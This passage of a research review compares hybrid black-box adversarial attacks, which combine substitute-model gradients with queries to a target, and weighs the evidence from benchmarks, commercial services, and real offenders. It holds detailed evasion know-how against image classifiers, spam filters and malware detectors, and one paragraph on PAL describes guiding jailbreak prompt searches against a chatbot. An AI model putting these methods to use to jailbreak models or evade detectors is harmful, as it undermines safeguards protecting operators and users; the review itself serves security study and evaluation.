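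Tests in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* suggest that some of the bias remains. With a budget of 100 queries per picture, CGAttack succeeded on 44% of pictures against ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, but on only 13% to 22% against five newer designs. MCGAttack succeeded on 83% against ResNet-50, averaging about four queries per success, and on 21% to 49% against the newer designs. This drop would be expected if the learned distribution fitted older networks best, but it doesn't prove surrogate bias, because the newer designs may simply be harder to fool.

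### Guidance when the target returns only a label

When the target returns only labels, the attacker can't measure how small changes to the input affect its scores. A search such as Boundary Attack instead takes random steps and rejects any that lose the label the attacker wants. A substitute's gradients can guide these steps so that more of them are useful.

The Biased Boundary Attack in *Guessing Smart* (2018) draws the random part of each step from smooth, low-frequency noise, then mixes in the substitute's gradient with a weight of one half. The researchers entered it in the targeted track of the Adversarial Vision Challenge and tested it against the five best defending models. Adding the substitute's gradient reduced the median size of the final perturbation by 37% compared with smooth noise alone. Together, smooth noise and the gradient reduced it by 53% compared with the original Boundary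 Attack. Most of the other winning attackers had trained much stronger substitutes for direct transfer, yet this attack beat most of theirs. A weak substitute can evidently still help find useful steps when the attacker uses the target's labels to reject the bad ones.

Later label-only attacks also use a substitute's gradients to choose queries. SQBA does this with a pretrained substitute. Prior-OPT, from Ma, Xu and colleagues, adds substitute gradients to a search over directions from the seed.

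### The near-orthogonality objection

If a substitute's gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's, it seems to give no information about which direction to move in. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the gradients of different ImageNet models were nearly perpendicular, with cosines all close to zero. Suya and colleagues found the same on MNIST and CIFAR10 when they compared the models' gradients on the images from each step of an attack on the substitutes. They concluded that a simple combination of the substitute's and target's gradients would not work, but left open whether a more sophisticated one might.

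The finding is probably correct, but it doesn't show that the gradients are useless, because in high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to one another. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, with the target's gradient. Suppose the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.05. The angle is still 87 degrees, and anyone would describe the cosine as close to zero. But this one direction captures 0.05², or 0.0025, of the squared gradient. A random direction captures 1/150,528 on average, so the attacker would need

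0.0025 × 150,528 ≈ 376

random directions, all perpendicular to one another, to capture as much. The attacker gets the substitute's direction without a query and can check it with one or two.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and the same cosine is much less useful on small images. It is as useful as about eight random directions on CIFAR10 and two on MNIST. This means Suya and colleagues made their measurements on images where a weak similarity between gradients helps least.

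Their doubts about simple combinations were partly justified. P-RGF saved few queries when it combined the two with a fixed weight of one half. The large savings came when the attacker estimated the cosine and adjusted the weight, or, as in GFCS, tried the substitute's direction and kept the step only if a query to the target showed that it helped.

A cosine measured at a single point may also understate how useful the direction is. Suya and colleagues suggest that gradients are noisy and can shift sharply when the picture changes slightly. An attacker takes fairly long steps, over which much of that noise should average out. This would help explain why the longer steps in Lord and colleagues' tests worked so well. It also fits the 2016 finding that different models' decision boundaries line up closely even though their gradients do not.

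The objection is stronger for targeted attacks. In the 2016 study, the researchers mapped the labels that models assigned on planes through a photograph, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. No plane contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker who stayed in one plane could not have reached most target labels. Suya and colleagues also pointed out that Cheng and colleagues had tested only untargeted attacks.

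Later studies give a partial answer. GFCS kept its advantage over SimBA-ODS in targeted attacks with four substitutes, but both methods use substitutes, so the comparison doesn't show how much either gains over a search that uses only queries. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) changed how the attacker computes the direction. They trained small classifiers on the substitute's intermediate layers to recognise the wanted label, then altered the picture so that the classifiers at several layers, as well as the substitute's output, favoured that label. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and DenseNet-121 as the target, targeted transfer was 57.9%, compared with 3.0% for a momentum attack on the output alone. They report that these perturbations also give a query search a better direction, and that relatively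 few queries bring targeted success above 90%. The method requires extra training for each label and layer.

### When the advantage disappears

A substitute's gradient stops helping when its cosine with the target's gradient falls to about 1/√D, the level of a random direction. This can happen partway through an attack. In Cheng and colleagues' attacks on Inception-v3, both the cosine and λ* fell as the attack went on. An attacker who kept following the substitute would waste steps on the difficult images, which take the most queries.

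The advantage also shrinks when the attacker has a better alternative to fully random directions. Useful perturbations tend to be smooth, so many searches draw random patterns on a coarse grid and enlarge them. If the grid has d values and its patterns together capture a share A² of the squared gradient, each random pattern captures A²/d on average instead of 1/D. A grid of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours has 7,500 values. If its patterns captured half the squared gradient, a substitute direction with cosine 0.05 would be worth about 38 random ones instead of 376. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, P-RGF's saving over random directions likewise fell when both attacks used such a grid, from 43% to 29% on Inception-v3 and from 56% to 33% on VGG-16.

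Developers can also try to make the target's gradients differ from the substitute's. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have perpendicular gradients within each pair and half to have parallel ones. The median transfer rate was about 17% for the perpendicular pairs and 92% for the parallel ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also found that attacks transferred less well between independently trained models of similar design the more the models' gradients differed. But the developers of the digit classifiers trained both models in each pair, whereas the owner of a real target doesn't have the attacker's substitute. The owner would have to train the target against some other model and hope that its gradients also end up different from the substitute's.

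### Attacks from 2026 that do without a substitute

Several of this year's attacks also use informed directions but don't get them from a substitute. The closest to the methods above is *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a label-only targeted attack that replaces the substitute with ordinary pictures that already have the wanted label. The attacker subtracts the seed from such a picture and keeps only the sign of each difference, which gives a direction in which every pixel value changes by the same amount. On ImageNet, directions from pictures of the wanted class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from pictures of other classes. The attacker varies the reference pictures to get many directions, tests each with one query, then refines one that works. GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other label-only attacks at every budget from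 500 to 5,000 queries.

Two other attacks use image generators and put no limit on how much individual pixels change, so their query counts cannot be compared with those of P-RGF or GFCS. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a query search inside a diffusion model, which builds a picture from noise in stages. At each stage, the attacker adjusts the unfinished picture according to the target's scores, and the diffusion model keeps the result looking natural. With 720 queries per picture, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven targets to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack. The attack in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities* searches over written editing instructions, such as a change of weather or background. Within 100 queries, it succeeded more often than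 CGAttack and MCGAttack on all eight targets.

Krone and colleagues' attack falls between attacks with a substitute and attacks without one, because the attacker trains a small network only after the queries begin.

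## Whether target queries improve on transfer alone

Most of the reductions in queries reported for hybrid attacks come from comparisons with a query search that has no substitute, so they measure the benefit of adding a substitute. Measuring the benefit of the queries requires comparing the hybrid with a transfer attack that uses the same substitutes but never uses the target's answers. Both attacks also need the same target, seeds, perturbation limit and computing time, and the attacks in published comparisons often differ in at least one of these.

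### What the two attackers must share

The choice of substitute can matter more than the attack. Researchers usually test transfer attacks with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute and a limit of 16/255, and count any wrong label as a success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept the limit and the goal but replaced ResNet-50 with a robust version of Swin-B, a vision transformer. Plain PGD, the basic attack that newer methods aim to improve on, then fooled four targets on 68.0% to 95.6% of pictures, averaging 78.5%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ten small steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other models on only 7.5% to 36.5%. The two sets of targets were not identical, but a hybrid tested with the better substitute would have a high success rate even if its queries added nothing.

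A fair test also has to give both attackers the same pool of substitutes and have them run the same number at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker holds 20 downloaded models and picks a different four at each step. A step takes no more computing than it would with four fixed models, but transferability was 8.5% higher than for existing attacks that use the same amount of computing.

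An easy task hides differences between attacks. In a survey by Suya and colleagues, the untargeted Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of pictures with its first query, which adds only random noise to the picture. A hybrid that fools such a target on half the pictures at the first attempt has therefore gained much less than 50 percentage points from its substitutes. Suya and colleagues recommend targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and robust targets, where attacks differ more. When they halved the limit to 8/255, for example, some untargeted attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time.

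### A stronger baseline reverses a ranking

ODS-RGF beat Square Attack in its original paper, where only ODS-RGF used substitutes. In the survey, ODS-RGF fell far behind a hybrid that tried candidates from the same substitutes before starting Square Attack. The hybrid succeeded on all images, while ODS-RGF failed on 2.3% of them.

However, the new comparison is also unequal, because an attacker could test the same candidates before running ODS-RGF. If 95% of them transferred and the rest were no harder than average, the average for ODS-RGF would fall from 1,242 queries to about 63. The same assumptions would account for the hybrid's average of 117. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Square Attack is the better search. It also doesn't measure what the queries added to transfer, because the published results don't include an attack that stops after the first candidate.

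An attack that ignores part of the target's feedback can also outperform attacks that use all of it. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a target that returns one label and its confidence score, with a budget of 100,000 queries. They adapted Square Attack to this setting by starting from an image of the wanted class and gradually shrinking its difference from the seed image while keeping the wanted label on top. This version did much better than NES, the only earlier attack designed for such feedback. SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better still, even though the score should have helped the other two attacks.

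### More computing instead of more queries

An attacker who makes no queries can still run the offline attack for longer. Suya and colleagues measured how much this helps by running 11 transfer attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The substitutes were DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the ordinary targets were other members of the same four families. Targeted attacks in the survey usually stopped after 40 steps, a limit taken from an earlier paper, but in this test each attack ran for 30 minutes per batch of five photographs.

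In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, the success rate of one attack that combines momentum with random resizing rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than Admix, a slower attack, needed for its 40 steps. At equal numbers of steps, the resizing attack was slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by drawing on different regions of the image. But it ran almost twice as fast and did better at equal running times.

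The same happens with pure query searches. The survey compared two untargeted label-only attacks on Inception-v3. One used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier answers and uses it to choose each new query. The other, RayS, is a simpler search that needs little local computing. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded much more often in a given running time. An attacker who limits queries to avoid detection could reasonably choose the Bayesian attack, while one who pays for computing by the hour could choose RayS.

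Queries can look more useful than they are if the hybrid attack gets more computation than the transfer-only baseline. A hybrid attack often runs more PGD steps between queries. If the baseline stops after its first ten steps, the measured benefit of queries includes whatever the extra steps achieved. BASES, which adjusts the weights of its substitute models, may have this problem because its later candidates appear to have received more steps than its first.

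More steps don't always help, though, and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. In the survey's experiments, the candidates fooled all the substitutes almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. The substitutes' loss was no better a guide. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, but the loss kept increasing until the end of the run. Suya and colleagues conclude that attackers should not rely on either measure.

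An attacker running a transfer attack can send the current image to the target every few steps and stop as soon as one fools the target. The attacker then uses the target's answers only to decide when to stop, not how to change the image. A hybrid attack that is meant to learn from the target should do better than this.

### TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, makes that comparison for attacks on ensembles, using CIFAR10 and ImageNet. It splits an attack with m substitutes into two problems, like the inner and outer loops of BASES. The attacker first crafts an image on the ensemble without querying the target, then uses the target's answers to adjust the ensemble's weights or other settings. The simple-average baseline skips the second problem and keeps every weight at 1/m. Other baselines are transfer attacks that make no queries.

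The benchmark compares eight published attacks with these baselines. Five appeared earlier in this report: Subspace Attack, SimBA-ODS, the 2019 hybrid, GFCS and BASES. The others are GAA and DSA, both from 2024, and DSWEA, from 2025. According to Brau and colleagues, the original tests used different numbers of substitutes: three for Subspace Attack, the 2019 hybrid and DSA; four for SimBA-ODS, GFCS and GAA; ten for DSWEA; and 20 for BASES. The benchmark applies consistent query budgets across its scenarios and measures the success rate and the average number of queries per success.

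The benchmark has three kinds of scenario. The substitutes and the target come from related model families in the similar ("homogeneous") kind and from unrelated families in the dissimilar ("heterogeneous") kind. The robust kind is like the similar one, but its targets are built to resist attacks. The conference abstract lists 17 settings in all, while the project's website lists 16 and doesn't explain the difference. The published abstract is more authoritative. The website also lists six scenarios, which are probably the three kinds on each of two datasets, and 15 attacks, which presumably include the baselines.

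The similarity of the substitutes to the target accounted for most of the attacks' success. Transfer rates were high when the substitutes were similar to the target and much lower when the ensemble came from other model families. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) likewise reports that success drops sharply when the substitutes are all convolutional networks and the target is a vision transformer. The original test of BASES used 20 substitutes, including several related to the targets, so it was close to the best case for a transfer attack.

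In *TransferBench*, using the target's answers to refine the attack added almost nothing. The abstract describes the benefit as "little to no", and the conference slides rank the existing attacks below the baselines in all scenarios. On the poster, Brau and colleagues report that an attacker who queried the target only to check for success, and never updated the ensemble's weights, did better than those who refined the attack. Queries were therefore still useful for checking success, but using them to adjust the ensemble did not help.

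An attack that learns from the target can do worse than one that ignores most of what the target returns, and BASES suggests how. The two candidates in each round differ only by a small change to one substitute's weight, about half a percent of the total in either direction. PGD uses only the signs of the combined gradient, and a shift that small reverses the sign only where the gradient was already near zero. The two images will often be nearly the same, so the attacker learns little more from the second query. An attacker who only checks for success can use that query on an image that has had more steps on the substitutes.

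This does not contradict the high success rates that Cai and colleagues reported, because they compared BASES with attacks that used many more queries. But on DenseNet-121 about three quarters of the first candidates had already succeeded, and nobody measured how many of the rest would have succeeded after further steps and a few more tests. Given the results in *TransferBench*, the best guess is that most of them would have.

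Robust targets remained difficult for every approach in the benchmark, and Brau and colleagues call attacks on them an open problem. Djilani and colleagues similarly found that BASES, even with robust substitutes, fooled a strongly robust vision transformer on only about one image in eight.

### An independent ranking

*BlackboxBench* (2023), another large benchmark, ranks attacks within each type. MCGAttack, which adapts a pretrained perturbation generator to each target, ranks first among attacks that use confidence scores, and CISA ranks first among label-only attacks. Among transfer attacks, SIA, which transforms the image before computing each gradient, is best for untargeted attacks, and Bayesian Attack is best for targeted ones.

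MCGAttack's first place supports the claim that substitutes make queries more efficient, since most of the score-based attacks it was ranked against use no substitute. It is weak evidence on whether queries improve on transfer alone, because the benchmark ranks transfer attacks separately. The split between SIA and Bayesian Attack is more useful here because it means that no single transfer attack is the right baseline for every hybrid. The best untargeted transfer method, for example, is too weak a baseline for a targeted hybrid.

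### A few queries and a long search

In the 2019 hybrid study, only 3.4% of candidates transferred on ImageNet, but the NES searches that started from the failures eventually succeeded on every image. Queries added a lot to a single transfer attempt, which at first seems to contradict *TransferBench*.

The two studies differ mainly in the number of queries they consider. *TransferBench* addresses attacks claimed to achieve high success with only a few. The 2019 searches needed an average of nearly 15,000 queries for each failed ImageNet candidate. The benchmark includes the 2019 hybrid, but a budget that suits BASES would end its search soon after it started. A low rank under those conditions shows that the hybrid is a poor choice for an attacker with few queries, but not how it would perform with several thousand.

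The longer query search may also succeed where refinement fails, because it can alter pixels in ways that no combination of the substitute models would. An attacker who only adjusts the ensemble's weights is limited to the images that the ensemble can produce.

The 2019 results have a weakness too, which is that the attacker gave up on transfer after one candidate. They could have gone on making candidates from the same photograph and testing them. Suppose each had only one chance in 5,000 of success, independently of the others. With 15,000 tests, about as many queries as the average search used, the chance of at least one success would be

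1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000 ≈ 95%

Assuming that candidates succeed or fail independently favors transfer alone, since candidates from one seed tend to fail together. Transfer alone would also take far more computation. In that study, each candidate took 100 steps on three substitutes, so 15,000 candidates would take 4.5 million gradient computations. The hybrid took 300 for its one candidate and none for the search that followed. An attacker with a large query budget and an ordinary computer would have good reason to prefer the search.

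Transfer attacks have also become much stronger since 2019. They now fail on fewer images, and the ones left for a query search are probably the hardest. We therefore can't infer from the old percentages how much a search would add today.

The missing experiment would compare two attackers who start from the same failed candidate, made with a current transfer attack. One would keep crafting new candidates and testing whether they succeed, while the other would begin a query search. Researchers would give both the same substitutes, seeds, target labels and perturbation limit, and plot success against running time and against the number of queries, from the first query to at least the 10,000th. The targets should include robust models and models unlike the substitutes, because when the substitutes closely resemble the target, a few more candidates will succeed on most images. If the search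 overtook repeated testing after, say, 300 queries, attackers would know when to switch. If it did so only after many thousands, a search would be worth starting only for attackers allowed almost unlimited queries.

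## What has been done against deployed systems

In most of these experiments, the target was a model on the researchers' own machines. A commercial service is harder to attack because its operator may compress or resize pictures before they reach the model, limit how many each customer can send, and combine the model's output with other checks.

Attacks on live systems prove different things depending on who carries them out. Researchers who fool a commercial service show that people with their skills and budget can do it, but not that anyone has a reason to. In an authorised test, the operator employs or invites the attackers, so the results can cover the whole system, though the testers often have more access than an outsider would. Only attacks by real offenders show that somebody found a method worth using for gain, and offenders usually don't publish their methods.

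### Early attacks on commercial services

The first attacks on commercial services targeted models that the researchers had trained on those services themselves, such as the digit classifiers in Papernot and colleagues' study. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attempt to protect a model hosted by Google by adding adversarial digits to its training data and retraining it. Digits made with a new substitute still fooled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds of substitute training, and 100% after six.

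*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) used the same Google service with security data, including a collection of spam. The attacker could send 1,000 probes and used the answers to fit a simple linear substitute. On the spam data, the substitute's accuracy was only 48.1%, but every attack built on it got past the classifier. A second attack, which used the probes without a substitute, also did well, and the main benefit of the substitute was that it made the attacks more varied.

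Ready-made services are a more realistic target because the attacker doesn't know how the operator trained the model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), an attack using only queries made Google Cloud Vision return a chosen wrong label. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that a hybrid attack using several substitute models succeeded against the same service in about 400 queries. The paper calls such attacks a "pervasive threat" because substitutes are easy to get and queries are cheap, but its evidence from live services is a single proof of concept.

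Attacks on cloud services can also succeed without a substitute model. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports success rates approaching 100% against image detectors on major cloud platforms, with a few thousand queries and no prior knowledge of the models. The researchers disclosed the weaknesses to the providers, who acknowledged them.

### A label-only hybrid on four services

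The most direct test of hybrids on live services comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, presented at USENIX Security. Their Dispersed Sampling Attack, or DSA, needs only the target's top label. The attacker starts with the picture to be altered and a second picture that already has another label, then repeats these steps:

1. The attacker adds random noise to the original picture and picks one substitute.
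2. They choose a size limit ε′ at random, between half the permitted size ε and the size L of the smallest perturbation that has worked so far. At the start, L is the distance between the two pictures.
3. They craft a candidate on the chosen substitute, within ε′, and send it to the target.
4. If it fools the target with a smaller perturbation than before, they keep it, lower L, and become more likely to pick the same substitute again.

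The chance of picking substitute i is

P(i) = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

where qᵢ is 10 plus the number of successful candidates from that substitute. The 10 stops one early success from dominating the choice. After 100 rounds per substitute, the attacker hands the best result to an ordinary label-only search.

Shen and colleagues tested DSA on image services from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Baidu and Tencent. They used 20 pairs of ImageNet pictures, four downloaded substitute models and a limit of 1,000 queries per pair. The services return a broad category and a narrower one, and only a change in the broad category counted as a success, so turning a beagle into a basset hound would probably have counted as a failure. The attacks were apparently untargeted, since the researchers left targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures for future work.

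The table compares DSA with a label-only version of the 2019 hybrid, which starts a search from a failed candidate. It gives the success rate and the average number of queries. Each failure counts as 1,000 queries. The pixel limit was 16/255.

| Service | DSA, Euclidean limit | 2019 hybrid, Euclidean limit | DSA, pixel limit | 2019 hybrid, pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90%, 171 | 45%, 564 | 70%, 335 | 50%, 519 |
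| Azure | 90%, 133 | 60%, 441 | 90%, 133 | 70%, 309 |
| Baidu | 90%, 139 | 65%, 387 | 85%, 168 | 65%, 362 |
| Tencent | 100%, 30 | 60%, 415 | 90%, 108 | 60%, 403 |

Failures account for most of these queries. On AWS, under the Euclidean limit, DSA used about 3,426 queries, and its two failures used 2,000 of them, so the 18 successes took an average of 79 each. The same calculation for every cell gives averages of 9 to 79 queries per success for DSA and 5 to 69 for the 2019 hybrid. Both attacks usually succeeded early or not at all, so the 2019 hybrid's long search rarely made a failed candidate succeed within 1,000 queries.

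With only 20 pairs, the rates are imprecise. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. DSA's lead on AWS under the Euclidean limit is large enough to be convincing, but several of its other leads amount to only four or five pictures.

A larger experiment on a local ImageNet model helps explain the lead. Testing one candidate once fooled the model on 76.6% of pictures. The 2019 hybrid reached 85.2% with an average of 1,041 queries, and DSA reached 99.1% with an average of 91. This is close to a direct comparison between searching from a failed candidate and testing more candidates, which worked much better. However, the search had only labels to work with and might have done better with scores.

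DSA gained little from learning which substitute to prefer. When the researchers picked substitutes at random, success on the same model fell only from 99.1% to 98.9%, and the average number of queries rose from 91 to 106. This fits the results in *TransferBench*, where DSA was one of the attacks that gained little from the target's answers. Nobody compared DSA on the live services with an attack that queries only to check for success.

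The live results also provide little evidence about targeted attacks. Shen and colleagues tested those only on local CIFAR10 models, using a substitute trained on different pictures from the target's. With the pixel limit, DSA succeeded in 31% to 54% of targeted attacks, compared with at least 94.9% of untargeted ones.

### Mistakes that inflate published success rates

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that many published attacks would do worse against real cloud services. Their longer paper, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), identifies three mistakes in earlier experiments.

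One mistake in attacking deployed systems is to ignore image encoding. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. This particularly affects query searches, which compare the target's answers to slightly different images, because a query is wasted if compression removes the difference between them.

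Some attacks also send images that no service would accept. Bandits, for example, doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255 while it estimates gradients.

The third mistake in experiments is to add the perturbation after resizing the image to the model's input size. An attacker outside the system has to alter the full-size image, which means searching a much larger space. A 3,000 by 2,000 pixel color photograph has 18 million values, while a 224 by 224 input has only 150,528.

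Wu and colleagues built their own cloud service, DeepAPI, around three standard ImageNet models. They attacked 1,000 pictures, one from each ImageNet class, using at most 1,000 queries per picture and changing each pixel by at most 0.05. They report significantly lower success rates through cloud services than on local models, although SimBA, the weakest of the three searches, succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings. They also report that a cloud service takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer a query, so a search with thousands of queries can last hours.

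Because DeepAPI uses well-known models, the researchers could separate the effect of the service from the effect of an unfamiliar model. But DeepAPI was built for research and lacks the monitoring or extra checks a commercial operator might add. The study also provides no direct evidence about hybrid attacks, because SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all rely only on queries.

Hybrid attacks probably lose less to these problems, because an attacker can craft a candidate offline to survive resizing and compression, and can test it without needing the target to respond to tiny changes. Shen and colleagues sent their pictures to the real services, so their results already include any such losses. The warning applies more to the many hybrid results that come only from local models.

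### Speech, malware and language models

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked voice assistants with sound clips containing hidden commands. They trained a small substitute on the answers to just over 1,500 queries and combined it with a large open-source speech recogniser unrelated to the target. For 98% of the commands they tried, at least one clip worked on the target devices, which included Google Home and Amazon Echo. An attacker could test several clips for each command, so 98% is not the success rate of a single clip.

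In malware detection, an attacker can't change bytes freely because the altered program must still run. *The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023) describes a hybrid attack in which a learning program chooses from a set of changes that preserve the malware's function. The attacker uses the target's answers to train a substitute, then practises the attack on it. Against three published detectors and one antivirus product, 32% to 73% of the altered files escaped detection. Many attacks failed even though the substitutes agreed with their targets on 97% to 99% of files.

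Attackers use open language models as substitutes for closed ones. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) used an open model to guide a search for prompts that make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. They report 84% success against GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 4% for the previous best method. These prompts are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attack doesn't have to keep its changes to the input small.

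Attacks on models that take both pictures and text are closer to the image experiments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered pictures using open models and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. This was a transfer attack, so they didn't use queries to guide how they altered the pictures. Newer models have replaced all of these targets, and we can't tell from these results how well the attacks would work on the newer models.

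### Cases recorded in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They left out ATLAS cases that lacked other documentation or relied on human effort alone. Their questions about each case included whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, whether the attack would have been useful to a real attacker, and whether anyone had carried it out maliciously.

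The table covers the cases most relevant to hybrids.

| Case | Who attacked | Substitute | Live queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers | No, they studied the product itself | Not needed |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers | Yes, a copy of the filter | Yes, through scored emails |
| Machine translation services | Researchers | Yes, an imitation model | Yes, to collect translations |
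| Chinese tax office | Offenders | None reported | Yes, through the live identity check |

Cylance's antivirus software used machine learning to recognise malware, plus a whitelist to avoid blocking harmless programs. Researchers worked out the whitelist from the product and added text from it to malicious files, which the software then accepted. Anyone could obtain the product, so the attackers could study the target directly and didn't need a substitute model. Raff and colleagues class this as a white-box attack and describe it as a rediscovery of the old trick of adding words typical of legitimate email to get spam past filters.

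The attack on Proofpoint's spam filter was a hybrid. The filter's metadata in each email revealed how it had judged that email, so each email worked as a query. The researchers used this information to build a copy of the filter, crafted evasive emails on the copy and used them against the real one. Raff and colleagues consider the remaining risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's detection system were unaffected. They also doubt that the attack would have achieved a real attacker's goals.

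In 2020, Wallace, Stern and Song built imitation models of commercial translation services and used them to craft inputs that the services translated wrongly. This makes their work a hybrid attack as well as model theft. Raff and colleagues treat it as model theft and question why anyone would copy one language pair from a service that offers over 100 languages, but one pair may be enough for a hybrid attack.

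The tax office case is the clearest crime among the eight. Offenders used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos of a person) to pass a facial recognition check, then issued fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. They impersonated real people convincingly instead of making slight changes that only a machine would misread. Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or in-person registration would protect better than a more robust model.

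ATLAS also includes authorised tests. In one, Microsoft's security team used a valid account to enter the network behind an internal Azure service, found the model file and training data, and prepared evasive inputs offline before sending them to the live service. Although the attack combined offline work with queries, it needed no substitute model because the team had the target's own. Attackers who have already broken into a network may therefore have little use for a hybrid attack.

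### What offenders do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by a team from industry and universities, argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics and draws on three case studies of real systems. Its project page provides screenshots of 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and entries to a 2021 contest in which participants tried to get phishing pages past machine-learning detectors.

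Later papers have widely repeated this claim, sometimes in a stronger form. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same team to say there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. These papers add no new observations of attackers.

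Attackers are likely to use simple tactics, because they have no reason to build a substitute model if an easier method works. Raff and colleagues point out that malware authors can already evade modern antivirus software with "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents and require no knowledge of machine learning. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense* describes blind changes to traffic as the most practical attacks, because they require no queries or knowledge of the model.

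A finished attack shows only part of how the offender made it. A screenshot of a phishing page with a blurred logo doesn't show whether the offender guessed that blurring would help, tried 50 versions against a detector, or first tested them on a similar model. The last two are systematic work against a model, even if the offender never computes a gradient.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could change files at random, measure the model's responses and keep the best version. According to the paper, this differs from a gradient attack mainly in how the attacker picks the changes to try. If the attacker ran the trials offline on a substitute and used a few live queries for the final test, this would be a hybrid attack without gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence therefore counts more strongly against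 sophisticated mathematics than against hybrid attacks in general.

### How much access outsiders have

An attacker can run a hybrid attack only if they can query the target and see its outputs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what third parties can do with their systems. Of these, 32.8% reported that outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs, but had no access to the model or its training data. Another 25.1% reported that outsiders had no access at all, and 7.4% reported that outsiders could send inputs but not see the outputs, which leaves only a transfer attack.

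Survey respondents also said how many queries outsiders could make. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Share of participants | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
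| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few participants reported a limit in that range. An attack can be used on any system that allows at least as many queries as it needs, including those with no limit. One that needs over 1,000 queries could therefore work on at most 24.1% of the participants' systems, while one that needs only a handful could work on up to 44.4%. This difference is the main practical argument for hybrids, since they can bring an attack within limits that would stop a pure search.

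Nearly half of the survey's participants (48.1%) said they take models from third parties and tune them on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker who correctly guesses which one was used can download it and use it as the substitute, since it is closely related to the target. Raff and colleagues make the same point about computer vision systems, which often start from networks trained on ImageNet.

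Knowing the starting point may not be enough. In a 2021 study cited by Raff and colleagues, at most 33% of transfer attacks succeeded when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the target's data and labels, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything. Many industrial systems are also quite different from the image classifiers in most hybrid research. Over half of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, while even a small CIFAR10 image has 3,072.

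The survey may understate what a determined attacker could do, because it grouped clients with employees and counted only outsiders' access, and an attacker could become a client. Participants also described only the access they knew about, and there may be more. They came mainly from Europe and North America, so their answers may not represent the industry elsewhere.

### What the lack of reported cases can tell us

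None of the cases above is a confirmed hybrid attack by an offender. How much we can infer from this depends on how likely such an attack would be to become public. For that to happen, the victim would have to notice it, recognise it as an attack and not an ordinary error, work out how the offender prepared it, and publish the result.

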